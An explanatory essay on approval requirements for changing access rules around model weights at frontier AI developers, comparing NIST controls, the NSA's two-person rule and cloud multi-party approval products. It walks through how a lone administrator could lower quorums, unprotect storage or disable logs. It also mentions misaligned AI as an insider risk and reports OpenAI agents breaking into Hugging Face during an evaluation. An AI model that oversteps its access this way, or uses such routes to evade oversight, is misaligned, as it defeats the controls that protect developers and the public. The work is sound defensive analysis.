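# Requiring stronger approval for access-rule changes than for ordinary access at frontier AI developers

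## Using access and changing the rules that grant it

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to a system or a file. In most large organizations, an employee signs in and requests something, and software checks the request against stored rules before allowing or refusing it. Those rules are also data on a computer, and somebody must be able to edit them because people change jobs and projects move. A company therefore has to protect both a valuable file and the rules that control access to it.

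At frontier developers, which build the most advanced AI models, the valuable file is often a set of model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a second person's agreement before an employee may access weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended this practice, which it called "two-party control", for all frontier AI systems. It is a separate question how many people, and which people, should have to agree before someone edits the rule behind that requirement.

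### A request to read model weights

A researcher at a frontier developer might want to read the weights of an unreleased model to test it. She first signs in with a password and hardware key, which show that she is the account's owner. The account is her identity in the system. Programs have identities too. For example, a training job that loads weights overnight signs in under its own account.

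Signing in does not by itself let her read the weights. She also needs a permission, a stored statement that a certain identity may take a certain action on a certain resource. Hers must allow "read" on the storage location that holds the weights. AWS's *How IAM works*, a guide to identity and access management on Amazon's cloud service, describes how the software checks each request. The request includes the identity, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the network address and the time. The software denies requests by default. A rule can allow a request, but a single rule that expressly denies it overrides any number that allow it. A company can also add an organization-level guardrail, a limit at the top of its cloud account structure that administrators lower down cannot remove. Where a guardrail exists, it must also allow the request.

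Companies usually bundle the permissions a job needs into a role and assign people or groups to it, rather than granting permissions to each person individually. The US standards body NIST writes in its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that roles simplify administration but raise risk when people in a role receive more access than their work requires.

A role is usually not enough to gain access to something as sensitive as model weights, and a colleague must also approve. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to storage that holds model weights needs multi-party approval, a technical control that blocks an action until a set number of other authorized people approve it. The grant expires after a fixed period, so a researcher who does not renew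 it loses access.

Suppose that at our researcher's company, members of a model-testing group may ask to read the weights, and one of six named colleagues must approve. Each grant lasts eight hours, and the system logs every read. The number of approvals needed, out of the people entitled to give them, is the quorum. Here it is 1 of 6, and a stricter company might choose 3 of 6. NIST uses the term dual authorization, or two-person control, for requiring two authorized people before an action goes ahead. Commercial products can require more approvals. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, for example, describes up to two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each.

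After requesting access, the researcher waits for approval. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a request in Amazon's approval product stays open for 24 hours, and an approver's silence counts as a rejection. If a colleague approves, the researcher can read the weights until the permission expires eight hours later. Ordinary access includes both using a permission and receiving one under the existing rules.

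The rules that grant access can also be changed. An administrator is a person or account able to change them, and an access-rule change is an edit to the rules, such as who is eligible, how many people must approve, or what the system logs. The software processes such an edit like any other request. AWS lists changing a group's membership alongside starting a server or deleting storage as actions an authorized identity can take. NIST, however, classes setting permissions and choosing which events to record as security functions that a company should open only to people or roles it has designated.

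### Four edits to the rule

The researcher's grant ends after eight hours, but an edit to the rule stays in force until somebody reverses it. Edits vary a good deal in what they give the editor and in who would notice them. The editor may be a dishonest administrator, a careless one, or an outsider who has taken over an administrator's account.

The mildest edit adds a person to the eligible group. The system would previously have rejected that person's request without any colleague seeing it. After the edit, the person can make a request but still needs one of the six approvers to agree. That approver is the person most likely to notice the change, because an unfamiliar name appears in the queue. This protection is weak if approvers assume that someone has already vetted everyone in the group, and groups change all the time as people join teams. Adding an account to the list of approvers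 does more damage, because a person who controls that account and another one could request access from one and approve it from the other.

If the required number of approvals drops from one to zero, the system grants the researcher's request at once, without a colleague's review. At a company that requires two approvals, a cut to one means that a single accomplice or stolen account is enough. The approvers are the people who would ordinarily notice, but in some products they would stop receiving notifications. Google Cloud emails approvers when a request needs their approval, so they get no email under a rule that requires none. Administrators whose addresses are on the rule still get an email each time a grant starts or ends, unless somebody has turned those emails off. Google Cloud's list of email events covers requests and grants but not edits that lower the quorum. Those edits are recorded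 in the audit log, so someone has to check the log to find them. In Amazon's product, once an approval team is active, a change to its quorum or members takes effect only if the team itself approves, so the approvers learn of the edit beforehand.

If the editor removes the storage location from the protected list, the quorum and approvers stay the same but no longer apply to this file. Approval systems cover only what someone has put under them. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* gives a predefined list of operations, all from its backup and payment-cryptography services, and OpenAI sets its policies to be strict or flexible for each resource. Once the weights are off the strict list, they fall under the looser rule for ordinary research storage. This edit gains the editor the most, because everyone with general access to that storage, including the editor, can then read the weights without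 asking and with no expiry date. Since these reads need no request, nobody is notified, though an attentive approver might eventually wonder why requests for that model had stopped.

A company can make this edit easier to see by keeping its settings in code that colleagues review. OpenAI requires multi-party approval before anyone merges code into the branch that configures its infrastructure, and an automated pipeline enforces the expected configuration at every infrastructure change, usually several times a day. A manual edit to a setting in that code would presumably last only hours. OpenAI does not say in its post whether AccessManager's own policies pass through the same pipeline.

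Turning off logging hides the use of access that the editor already has or has just obtained through one of the other edits, but it grants no new access. Whether it works depends on which log is involved and on the level of the editor's account. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes records of configuration and permission changes that customers cannot disable. That guarantee does not cover the separate records of who read which data, so an administrator in our example could not conceal the edit but might conceal the reading. On Amazon's cloud, a company can create one log for all its accounts. According to AWS, lower-level accounts can see that this log exists but cannot alter or delete it. An administrator of the top-level account can, and cutting the link between the logging service and the organization would delete the shared log for every account below. The people who read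 the logs are best placed to notice, which is one reason NIST advises that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit function.

### What weights are worth, and to whom

Developers' own descriptions of their weights show why permission to read them deserves this much attention. OpenAI calls its unreleased weights core intellectual property. In May 2025, Anthropic gave a reason beyond commercial value: someone who obtains the weights could use the model without its deployment protections. Those protections include classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are not part of the weights, so a thief could run the model without them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues concluded in a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute,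 that stealing the weights gives an attacker an almost unrestrained ability to abuse the model.

Someone can also reach that position without copying the weights. Developers run models internally before release, sometimes in versions without the filters applied to outside customers. An employee, or someone using an employee's account, who gains permission to use such a version has much of what the thief wanted. The access rules for internal models therefore matter as well as the rules for the weight files.

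Access rules most directly affect people who already have an account. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US government definition of insider risk as the threat that an insider will use authorized access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". "Unwittingly" covers an employee whom an attacker has tricked. Software treats an honest administrator, a corrupt one and a stranger with the administrator's stolen credentials much the same. OpenAI presents its approval system as a defense against both unauthorized internal access and the compromise of employee accounts.

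Theft by insiders at AI companies has already reached the courts. According to the Justice Department, trial evidence showed that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material containing Google's AI trade secrets to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, while he was in talks with one Chinese technology company and founding another. A jury convicted him in January 2026. xAI has made a similar accusation in a civil suit. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports the company's claim that Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its model Grok. This is only xAI's account. Ding took documents, not weights, and neither case shows how often insiders change access rules as part of a theft. The cases do show that employees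 of AI companies have had the motive to steal and, in Ding's case, nearly a year in which to do it. When Anthropic announced its stricter security in 2025, it listed defenses against more sophisticated insiders among the things it still had to improve.

An insider can also be an AI model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that a model whose goals have drifted from what its developers intended, working inside a government agency with real permissions, can pose functionally the same risk as a member of staff. AI developers face a version of this risk in their own research systems. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. After the break-in, OpenAI paused runs of its frontier models in research clusters where the models could execute code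 or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before restoring it. Software can also be the approver, as in Google Cloud, where administrators can name automated agents to that role. The further concern that a few people inside a developer might use its models to seize power mainly affects who should have the right to approve.

### Emergency access

Any approval rule can fail in an emergency. For example, an intruder might be copying the weights while the company's sign-in service is down, and none of the six approvers can log in to let a responder reach the storage. For such cases companies keep emergency access, a procedure that skips normal approval and that others review afterwards. Engineers often call it break-glass access. AWS's *Break glass access* explains that the name comes from breaking glass to pull a fire alarm, and it reserves the procedure for events such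 as a failure of the sign-in service, a security incident involving that service, or the loss of a company's entire cloud team.

Emergency access can skip normal approval and still require two people. AWS describes a common arrangement in which one trusted employee has the emergency account's password and another has its hardware key, so using the account typically takes both. It also advises companies to set off alarms whenever the account is used. NIST allows emergency accounts to bypass the usual authorization and provides for switching them off automatically after a set time. It separately describes an "audited override" of access controls for situations such as a threat to life.

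Emergency access can involve both using access and changing the rules that grant it. In the example, the responder only needs to read and lock down a storage location. But AWS also wants its emergency role to be able to update an organization's guardrails and, in the situations it lists, bypass them. The account used to secure the weights could then also change the rule that protects them.

### Three positions

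A frontier developer that requires a colleague to approve each reading of the model weights still has to decide what an administrator must do before changing that requirement. The disagreement is about whether changing a rule should require stronger approval than a single use of access under it, meaning more approvers or approvers from elsewhere in the company. One position is that every access-rule change should require stronger approval. A narrower position is that only a short list of changes should, such as lowering a quorum or turning off logs, with the rest left to the ordinary process. A third is that the approvals already in place for ordinary access, along with logs and later review, are enough for rule changes too.

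## The case for a higher bar on every change to access rules

Let A be the number of people who must agree before anyone reads the model weights, and let C be the number who must agree before anyone edits the rule that sets A. Both numbers include the person who asks for access or makes the edit. They count only independent people, meaning that control over one does not bring control over another. A manager and an assistant who signs whatever the manager sends count as one person, and so do two accounts that one employee holds.

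At the company in our example, A is 2 (the researcher plus one of the six approvers). A is also 2 under Anthropic's two-party control, which requires staff to give a coworker a business reason for time-limited access. That control might also cover the system that stores the access rules, but Anthropic gives no separate number for changing them.

A determined insider can get the weights in two ways. They can win over enough people to satisfy the access rule, which takes A people. Or they can change the rule so it no longer stops them, which takes C people, and then read the weights without asking anyone else. The insider will pick whichever way takes fewer people, so the company's protection is the smaller of A and C.

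Suppose A is 2 and C is 1. An administrator who wants the weights can, alone, cut the required approvals from one to zero, make sure their own account is eligible, read the file, and restore the rule. The approval requirement still stops researchers who cannot edit the rule and outsiders who have stolen a researcher's account, but it does not stop an administrator or anyone who holds an administrator's credentials.

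If the company raises C to 2, the administrator needs a colleague to agree to the edit, so both ways of getting the weights take two people. If it raises C to 3, the insider can skip the rule change and find one willing approver instead, which still takes two people.

| People needed to read the weights (A) | People needed to change the rule (C) | Fewest people who can get the weights |
|---|---|---|
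| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

The same reasoning applies to the setting that fixes C, because somebody can edit that too. If one administrator can lower C from 2 to 1, the company is back to the case in the first row of the table, so the number that matters is the smallest one at any level.

### What the count leaves open

The argument shows that the approval bar for changing access rules (C) must not be lower than the bar for ordinary access (A). That is already a substantial demand. A company fails to meet it if it requires two people for every read but lets one administrator rewrite that requirement. But the argument gives no reason to set C higher than A, so the case for a higher bar needs a further argument.

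The risk depends partly on the size of each group. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of being compromised at any given time, meaning that they are dishonest or have lost control of their account. Twenty researchers may ask for the weights, six other colleagues may approve, and ten administrators outside both groups may edit the rule. The chance of at least one compromised researcher and at least one compromised approver is about 1.1%. The chance of at least one compromised administrator, which is all an attacker needs when C is 1, is about 9.6%. The chance falls to about 0.4% when C is 2, because the attacker then needs two compromised administrators, and to about 0.01% when C is 3.

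An attacker succeeds if either way works, so the two risks roughly add. The total falls from about 10.5% to 1.5% when C goes from 1 to 2, but only to about 1.1% when C goes from 2 to 3. Nearly all of the benefit comes from raising C to equal A. If thirty people can edit the rule, however, the chance of two bad administrators is about 3.6%, more than three times the risk from researchers and approvers. Requiring a third approver for rule changes would cut that chance to about 0.3%. The company could also have fewer administrators.

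These figures assume that any two compromised people would act together. That is right for one outside attacker who has stolen both accounts, but too pessimistic for two dishonest employees, who would have to find each other, and too optimistic if one phishing campaign catches several administrators. The true percentage is unknown and depends on who is attacking, which RAND's security levels are meant to grade. Two approvers from a large group may be weaker protection than two from a small one, so C can be lower than A in practice even when a company's rules make them equal.

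### Reasons to go above A

Supporters of a higher bar can also argue that a bad rule change does more damage than a bad read, or that extra approval is less burdensome for rule changes than for reads. Either would justify setting C above A even where the head count does not.

A single edit to an access rule can expose many assets, whereas wrongly approving one researcher's request exposes one model to one person. If the same rule protects every unreleased model, an administrator who lowers its quorum exposes all of them to everyone in the eligible group. The edit may also affect things nobody had in mind, since the people who build a system often do not know everything that depends on it. This argument is weaker when rules are narrow, because changing a rule that covers one file and five people exposes only that file to those five people. It is also weaker when ordinary permissions are very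 wide, as with a backup program that may be able to read everything, or when one model matters far more than the rest, since a single read of its weights would cause most of the possible loss.

A rule change has no expiry date, so a mistaken approval stays in effect until someone reverses it, while a mistaken approval of read access ends when the access expires. This argument is strongest for carelessness, such as when an engineer loosens a rule for a test and forgets to tighten it. It is weaker for theft, because a thief who copies the weights within eight hours doesn't need longer access. It does not apply where software regularly resets the configuration to an approved state, as OpenAI's pipeline does for the infrastructure it covers, or where the company sets expiry dates on rule changes.

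Some edits to access rules keep later misuse from being recorded. If a colleague wrongly approves a read, the log still shows who read what, and an investigator can work backward from it. When the wrongly approved change turns off that log, the investigator has much less to work with, and the company may never learn that there was anything to investigate. Only a small minority of edits have this effect, however. Adding a person to a group, for example, hides nothing. Companies can also keep logs where the administrators under scrutiny cannot alter them, either on a separate system or on storage that allows each record to be written only once, so that no edit can erase existing records.

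The last reason is that a higher bar on rule changes can add little work. Suppose the company handles 400 requests to read weights each month and edits the rules around them four times. Requiring another approver would add 400 approvals a month if it applied to reads, but only four if it applied to edits. Rule changes also tend to be less urgent than a researcher's work, so a day's wait does less harm. This argument depends on changes being rare, and in some companies they are not. Under the definition used here, adding a new hire to an eligible group is an access-rule change, and at a growing AI developer that could happen every day. If the company makes 400 edits a month, the saving disappears, and the approvers will probably start to approve by habit, so fewer people will actually check the changes.

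None of these reasons covers every change. Taking a departed employee off a list, for example, neither grants access nor hides anything. The most plausible argument for applying the higher bar to harmless edits too is that an attacker can exploit the process of sorting them from dangerous ones. Groups often contain other groups, so an administrator who adds a name to what looks like a project mailing list may be indirectly adding it to the group of people who can ask for weights. If every edit needs the same approval, nobody has to spot this in advance. The drawback is that reviewers see many routine requests. The strength of the argument depends on how well software can trace what an edit will actually do.

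### Two people in NIST's catalogue

US government guidance supports the higher bar less than one might expect. NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) describes dual authorization in three relevant controls. Each has a code, in which a number in parentheses marks an addition to a basic control.

- AC-3(2), under access control, requires two authorized people to approve "privileged commands" or other actions that the organization selects. NIST gives reducing insider risk as its purpose.
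- CM-5(4), under configuration management, requires two people to approve and implement changes to the system components and system-level information that the organization selects. NIST wants both to have the skill to judge whether a change correctly carries out what the organization approved.
- AU-9(5), under audit, requires two people before anyone moves or deletes the audit information that the organization selects.

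Each control requires two approvals. A company could apply AC-3(2) to reading model weights but leave its access rules off the list for CM-5(4). A would then be 2 and C would be 1, and the company could still truthfully report that it uses NIST's dual authorization. Neither control refers to the other, so nothing in the text prevents this. NIST also does not press organizations to adopt AC-3(2). Its companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems*, assigns controls to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems and does not include AC-3(2) for any of them.

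NIST does treat rule changes more strictly than access in other ways. It classes account and file permissions as configuration settings, and its basic control on configuration change, CM-3, covers the kinds of change an organization chooses to control. The organization must review each proposed change of those kinds, with explicit attention to security, before approving it. NIST gives standing boards as examples of the reviewing body, and an addition to the control puts security and privacy staff on them because a change can have side effects that its proposer did not intend. Ordinary access gets no such review, only a check by the software against the rules.

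Two additions to the basic access control go further. AC-3(3) bars anyone with access to information from changing the rules that govern that access, except subjects the organization has expressly trusted. (AC-3(4) is looser and lets the holder of access change the rules.) AC-3(5) blocks access to security-relevant information, including access control lists, except when the system is in a secure state and not operating, for example during maintenance. That is much stricter than any condition NIST places on reading a file, but a developer whose systems train and serve models around the clock would struggle to meet it.

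So NIST supports sending rule changes to different people, and sometimes to a more deliberate process. None of its controls on access enforcement, configuration change or log protection requires a third approver, so a company that wants to set C at 3 will have to justify that on other grounds.

In all three of its dual-authorization controls, NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty among individuals to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation breaks up pairs who could otherwise arrange to approve each other's requests. In our example any one of the six approvers can approve a change, so a dishonest administrator with a single accomplice among them can use that accomplice at any time. If only one approver is on duty each week, the accomplice is available one week in six, but the administrator can usually choose when to propose a change and can wait for that week. Rotation helps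 more if the software picks the approver at random after the request arrives, though the administrator might still withdraw the request and try again unless somebody notices the pattern. Rotation also spreads the power to approve across more people over time, and the earlier arithmetic is a reason to keep that group small.

### The NSA's two-person rule

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a system administrator's permissions, leaked its documents in June 2013. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, testified that month that it had about 1,000 system administrators, The Washington Times (2013) reported. He announced the rule in a television interview a few days later. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes a news report that the rule would require a second check on each attempt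 to reach sensitive information, and that some intelligence agencies already had such a rule. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes a fuller account, in which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a two-person team could enter the locked server rooms. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

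The rule raised the count A from one to two for the administrators. Alexander's descriptions concern reading and moving information, not editing access rules, though a second administrator in the room would presumably see an edit too.

ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reports that he also planned to replace most administrators with automation. On the invented 1% figure used above, an agency with 1,000 administrators would almost certainly have at least two bad ones, while one with 100 would have about a one-in-four chance. The 1% is surely too high for staff with security clearances, but a two-person rule does become weaker as more people become eligible to be the second person.

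Congress later asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check what the NSA had done, which led to the report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and visited four sites. The NSA had drawn up 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives in response to the leaks, and in June 2015 it told the congressional intelligence committees that 34 were complete. The auditors chose seven that dealt with privileged access, meaning permissions above those of a normal user, because they judged the risk there to be higher.

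The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had effectively carried out two of the seven measures, a new tiered model of administration and a count of its administrators. It had partly carried out two more, which required two-person access to data centers and machine rooms and a second proof of identity when administrators sign in. The other three had not worked, because the agency had not fully put in place the technology to monitor privileged users or reduced the number of those users or the number of people allowed to copy data to removable media.

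On two-person access, the auditors found that sites followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter, but that controls inside were looser. At three of the four sites, they saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee the people in the rooms. Two people might enter together, and then one of them could get to the data through an unlocked rack while the other looked elsewhere.

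The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went worse. Before the leaks, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials told the auditors that the figure they reported in June 2013 came from a manual spreadsheet they no longer had. The agency then stripped some users of their privileges and made them reapply. It presented the resulting total as a reduction, but the auditors thought it should have been the baseline for future reductions. The number then rose steadily until May 2016.

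The inspector general blamed the lack of a strategy and of any way to measure whether an initiative was complete. NSA officials replied that they had taken a "tactical and reactionary approach" because the danger was urgent, and that they were proud of how much they had improved security in a short time. Both accounts may be right. The agency had good reason to take insiders seriously and the authority to impose rules on its staff, but its two-person rule was still incomplete three years after Snowden.

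This is limited evidence for the present question. The public version of the report is heavily redacted, and Government Executive (2017) says it was released in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The auditors tested an initiative on entry to rooms, so they did not establish whether a second administrator watched each attempt to reach data. They also did not compare different numbers of approvers. However, the NSA's reply is relevant to the premise that rule changes are rare. The agency told the auditors that its "mission requirements shift daily" and that its systems and administrators have to adapt constantly. Such an organization probably changes its access rules often, and a frontier developer may well be in a similar position.

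The auditors' finding closest to rule changes was about how people became privileged users. They recommended procedures to make approvers follow a consistent process when granting privileged access. The NSA agreed, but the inspector general sent the agency's response back because it did not say what the NSA would do.

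## The case for a higher bar on a short list of changes

A company could instead reserve the higher bar for the few access-rule changes that would do the most harm, and treat the rest like any other change to its systems. At the company in our example, the list might contain lowering the quorum for reading weights, adding someone to the six approvers, taking the storage location off the protected list, and turning off the log of reads. An administrator making one of these changes would need two other people to agree. Adding a new hire to the model-testing group would need only one colleague's review, as routine changes do.

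A short list helps mainly by saving approvers' attention. If 12 of the 400 monthly edits in the earlier example are on the list, the extra approver reads only those 12 and has time to call the administrator and ask what each change is for. Rare requests also stand out, so an approver who sees a change to the quorum only twice a year will want to know the reason for it.

Supporters usually want software to enforce the list as well. A written policy that two people must agree to a change works only if administrators follow it, and a dishonest administrator won't. If the cloud platform blocks the change until enough people approve it, an administrator can't make the change by ignoring the policy. Amazon, Google and Snowflake, which runs a cloud service for storing and analyzing company data, all offer such features.

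### From request to execution on Amazon's cloud

Amazon's version, AWS Multi-party approval, divides the work into three jobs. The requester is the person or program seeking approval for an action. The administrator sets up and manages approval teams, and the approvers on a team vote on requests. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* advises companies to give each user only one of these jobs. A team needs at least three approvers and a quorum of at least two, according to AWS's *Update an approval team*. The administrator picks the approvers from the company's user directory, and the team starts work only after they have all accepted the invitation.

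AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that when someone requests a protected operation, meaning one that Amazon has put on its list, the software first checks the requester's ordinary permissions. If the requester lacks them, the request stops there and the approvers are not notified. Otherwise the software holds the operation as pending and emails the approvers. They open a web portal that shows the requester, the operation, the account and region, and any comment the requester added. If the team has five approvers and a quorum of three, the software carries out the operation as soon as the third approves, without waiting for the other two votes.

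The operation uses the requester's own permissions and runs only if the requester still has them. If the security team removes a stolen account's permissions after the thief makes a request, a later approval has no effect. Approvers can look up the result in the portal but get no email about it, so one who voted against a request may not learn that three colleagues approved it.

When Amazon extended the feature to a second service in April, AWS (2026) noted that approvers must agree even if the requester already has every permission the operation needs. A company wants this safeguard against administrators because they rarely lack permissions.

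Because a team must approve changes to its own quorum and members, an administrator alone cannot replace approvers who might refuse. The administrator's proposal becomes a draft, and the team has 24 hours to vote on it while the old settings stay in effect. If the draft adds approvers, each of them then has another 24 hours to accept, and the whole update fails if any of them refuses or misses the deadline. Detaching a team from what it protects also requires the team's approval. AWS explains in its guide to Payment Cryptography, a service that manages encryption keys for payments, that one person could otherwise remove the protection.

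AWS describes only one quorum per team, so a vote to change the team takes as many approvals as any other vote. Three members of a 3-of-5 team can agree to cut the quorum to two. The shared quorum stops a lone administrator from weakening the rule, as the earlier count of people requires, but it makes changing the rule no harder than getting approval under it.

A team that must approve changes to its own membership can also lock itself out. If three of the five approvers leave the company, the remaining two cannot reach the quorum to vote in replacements, and the administrator has to use a separate recovery procedure. In March, AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test approvals, which are meant to catch the problem earlier. The administrator selects a whole team or particular members, who then have to respond to a practice session through the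 usual portal. AWS recommends running a test every 90 days.

According to AWS's *Baseline an approval team*, teams deteriorate when people leave, administrators pick the wrong approvers or set the quorum badly, or approvers stop paying attention. AWS counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, or when the approver's account no longer works. A test shows that approvers will answer, but not whether they would refuse a bad request. A team that receives four practice prompts a year and almost no real ones could get used to saying yes.

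### Seven protected operations

AWS lists seven operations that the feature can protect, and customers cannot add others. Four are in AWS Backup and concern logically air-gapped vaults, which are backup stores that Amazon isolates from the rest of the customer's systems. These four are giving a separate recovery account access to a vault's contents, revoking that access, attaching an approval team to a vault, and detaching one. The other three, in Payment Cryptography, are importing a root certificate, which establishes whose keys the service will trust, attaching an approval team, and detaching one.

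General permission edits are not on the list. An administrator can give a user new permissions, add someone to a group, rewrite the permissions on a storage location or change an organization-level guardrail without going through Multi-party approval. Amazon does apply the short-list idea to its own approval rules, since four of the seven operations concern which team, if any, guards something. But none of the four edits in our example would trigger a vote. If the company kept a backup of the weights in one of these vaults, the team would have to agree before anyone gave a recovery account access to the backup, while the working copy would not have this protection.

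The list is odd because of the feature's original purpose. AWS launched it for customers who lose control of their cloud account, for instance to an attacker with the account's highest credentials. The customer keeps an approval team in a second organization, and that team can give a clean account access to the backups. The attacker cannot block this. This use is closer to emergency access approved by several people than to a check on administrators.

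The list has grown slowly. In January 2026 AWS listed only the four backup operations, and it added the payment ones at the end of April. AWS also advises against the feature for operations that must happen immediately and where the risk does not justify the work of running approval teams. This advice supports a short list, but it is weak evidence that a short list protects a company well, because AWS also has commercial reasons not to slow its customers down.

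### Limits set at the top of the organization

Organization-level guardrails can reduce the number of edits that need extra approval. AWS, for example, has service control policies, which it describes as controlling which actions are allowed across a company's accounts. These policies limit the permissions that lower-level administrators can grant, but don't grant any themselves.

Google Cloud's counterpart, organization policies, mostly limits how people may set up resources. A company can use one to stop its projects from giving access to outsiders, or to forbid creating downloadable keys for program accounts, which staff tend to copy and lose track of. Projects inherit these limits from the organization, and a project's own administrator cannot lift them without a further role that the company grants at the top.

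Suppose our company keeps its weights in one Amazon account run by eight administrators. Without a guardrail, nearly any permission edit in that account might open the weights to somebody, so a careful company would have to inspect them all. It could instead write a service control policy under which only the approval system's own role may read the storage location, and only a small central team may edit that role, the location's sharing settings or the logs. The eight administrators can then edit other permissions as they like without exposing the weights. The higher bar has to cover only a handful of changes:

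- rewriting the guardrail or detaching it from the account
- moving the account to a part of the organization that the guardrail doesn't cover
- changing who belongs to the central team
- anything the central team does to the role, the sharing settings or the logs

The example also reserves the sharing settings for the central team, because service control policies apply only to identities inside the organization. If the guardrail restricted only reading, an administrator could share the storage location with an outside account, and the guardrail would not stop that account from reading it.

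Guardrails address part of the earlier problem with nested groups. Someone who joins a powerful group through a mailing list still cannot read the weights directly, since only the approval system's role can. But that person may now be eligible to request access, because the system keeps its own list of who may ask and the guardrail does not limit it. Changes to eligibility therefore need their own check.

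A guardrail written too tightly can also stop a legitimate training job overnight, and only a few people have the authority to fix it. Amazon's service control policies do not restrict the organization's top-level account, and the approval feature described above does not cover edits to the policies. A company that relies on guardrails therefore needs another way to require several people for the edits that now matter most. It could keep the guardrails in code and require several reviewers before anyone merges a change, as OpenAI does for its infrastructure settings.

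### What Google and Snowflake protect

On Google Cloud, a company could use Privileged Access Manager, the approval product described earlier, so that nobody has standing permission to edit organization policies and administrators must request that role for a few hours at a time. The company can set a very high bar for approval, but someone who approves two hours in the role does not know which policies the administrator will change, or how many. On the other hand, administrators need approval before they can make any edit the role allows, including dangerous ones that nobody thought to list.

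Google Workspace, a suite of email, calendar and document software, takes the opposite approach and requires approval for changes to individual settings. If a super administrator, the most powerful kind of administrator, tries to turn off the requirement that employees use two-step verification (a second proof of identity at sign-in), the software holds the change until another administrator approves it. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* explains that the approver sees the current setting beside the proposed one. An approved change takes effect automatically, and a request that nobody answers expires after three days. While a request is pending, the software blocks any other request to change the same settings.

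An undated Google help page, apparently written around the 2024 launch, lists six settings, all about how users sign in, stay signed in or recover their accounts. Google's current table has fifteen entries, including single sign-on through an outside company, sharing of calendars and groups, and domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act on behalf of every user in the organization. Only a second super administrator can approve changes to two-step verification, account recovery or domain-wide delegation.

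Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes two other changes. Customers can now choose which settings need approval, whereas before they had to require it for all or none. Reviewers must also have permission to make the change themselves. Google wants to keep people with inadequate permissions from approving changes, and someone who manages a setting is more likely to understand an edit to it. The requirement also means that a company cannot bring in a reviewer from outside the group who could have made the change without giving that person administrative powers.

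Sources conflict on whether Google turns the feature on by default. Google's undated help page says it is on for organizations with two or more super administrators, and Grimes repeats this in *Google's Multi-Party Approval Process Is Great, but Not Unphishable*, a blog post written for the security-training company KnowBe4 soon after the launch. But the April launch notice from Google (2024) gives the default as off, as do Help Net Security's *New Google Workspace feature prevents sensitive security changes* and Google's later notices from August 2024, June 2025 and December 2025. The help page was probably wrong, or described a default that never took effect. A company that wants this protection should assume that it has to turn it on.

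A developer should also check who can turn off the approval requirement. Under Google's instructions, a super administrator only has to sign in and uncheck a box, and that switch is not among the settings that need approval. Once it is off, sensitive changes no longer create approval requests. One super administrator can therefore apparently remove the requirement, change a setting and restore the requirement without anyone else's agreement, though Google's log may record each step. Amazon prevents this by making the approval team vote.

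Snowflake made multi-party approval generally available on August 4, 2026. *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) divides the operations a customer can protect into three groups. The first covers administrators' powers, such as granting or revoking administrative roles, disabling multi-factor authentication and changing how long the system retains data. The second covers policies on networks, sessions, authentication and passwords, and the third covers connections to outside sign-in systems. Snowflake's list is closer than Amazon's seven operations to what a frontier developer would want because it includes changes to who is an administrator, but it doesn't include granting ordinary roles.

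Kawabata (2026), in *[New Feature] Snowflake's Multi-party Approval is now generally available*, tested the feature on a trial account the following week. Kawabata writes for Classmethod, a Japanese firm that helps companies adopt Snowflake. The test used network policies, which list the internet addresses that users may connect from. When Kawabata tried to add a range of addresses to a policy in use, the software blocked the command and created a request. After Kawabata gave a reason and the request was approved from the approver's account, the same command worked. The approval did not cover a version with one number changed, which would have admitted a smaller range, so the software treated it as a new request.

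Amazon carries out the operation as soon as the quorum is complete, while Snowflake requires the requester to run the identical command again within three days. Snowflake's requester cannot swap in a different change after approval, but can choose when to make the approved one, such as on a Saturday night when fewer people are watching.

Every Snowflake approval policy must contain a rule that requires approval for changes to the policy itself. The rule also covers some settings for signing in through an outside system, because an attacker who controlled them could sign in as an approver. Kawabata found that replacing the policy did need the approver's agreement. If all the approvers become unavailable, the customer has to file a formal request with Snowflake support.

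The three features compare as follows on the two numbers that matter most for the argument about A and C.

| Feature | Fewest people who can make a listed change, including the requester | Can one administrator remove the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval | Three, if the requester is not on the team | No, the team must agree |
| Google Workspace | Two | Apparently yes, for a super administrator |
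| Snowflake | Two on the default settings | No, unless the policy lets requesters approve their own changes with a single vote |

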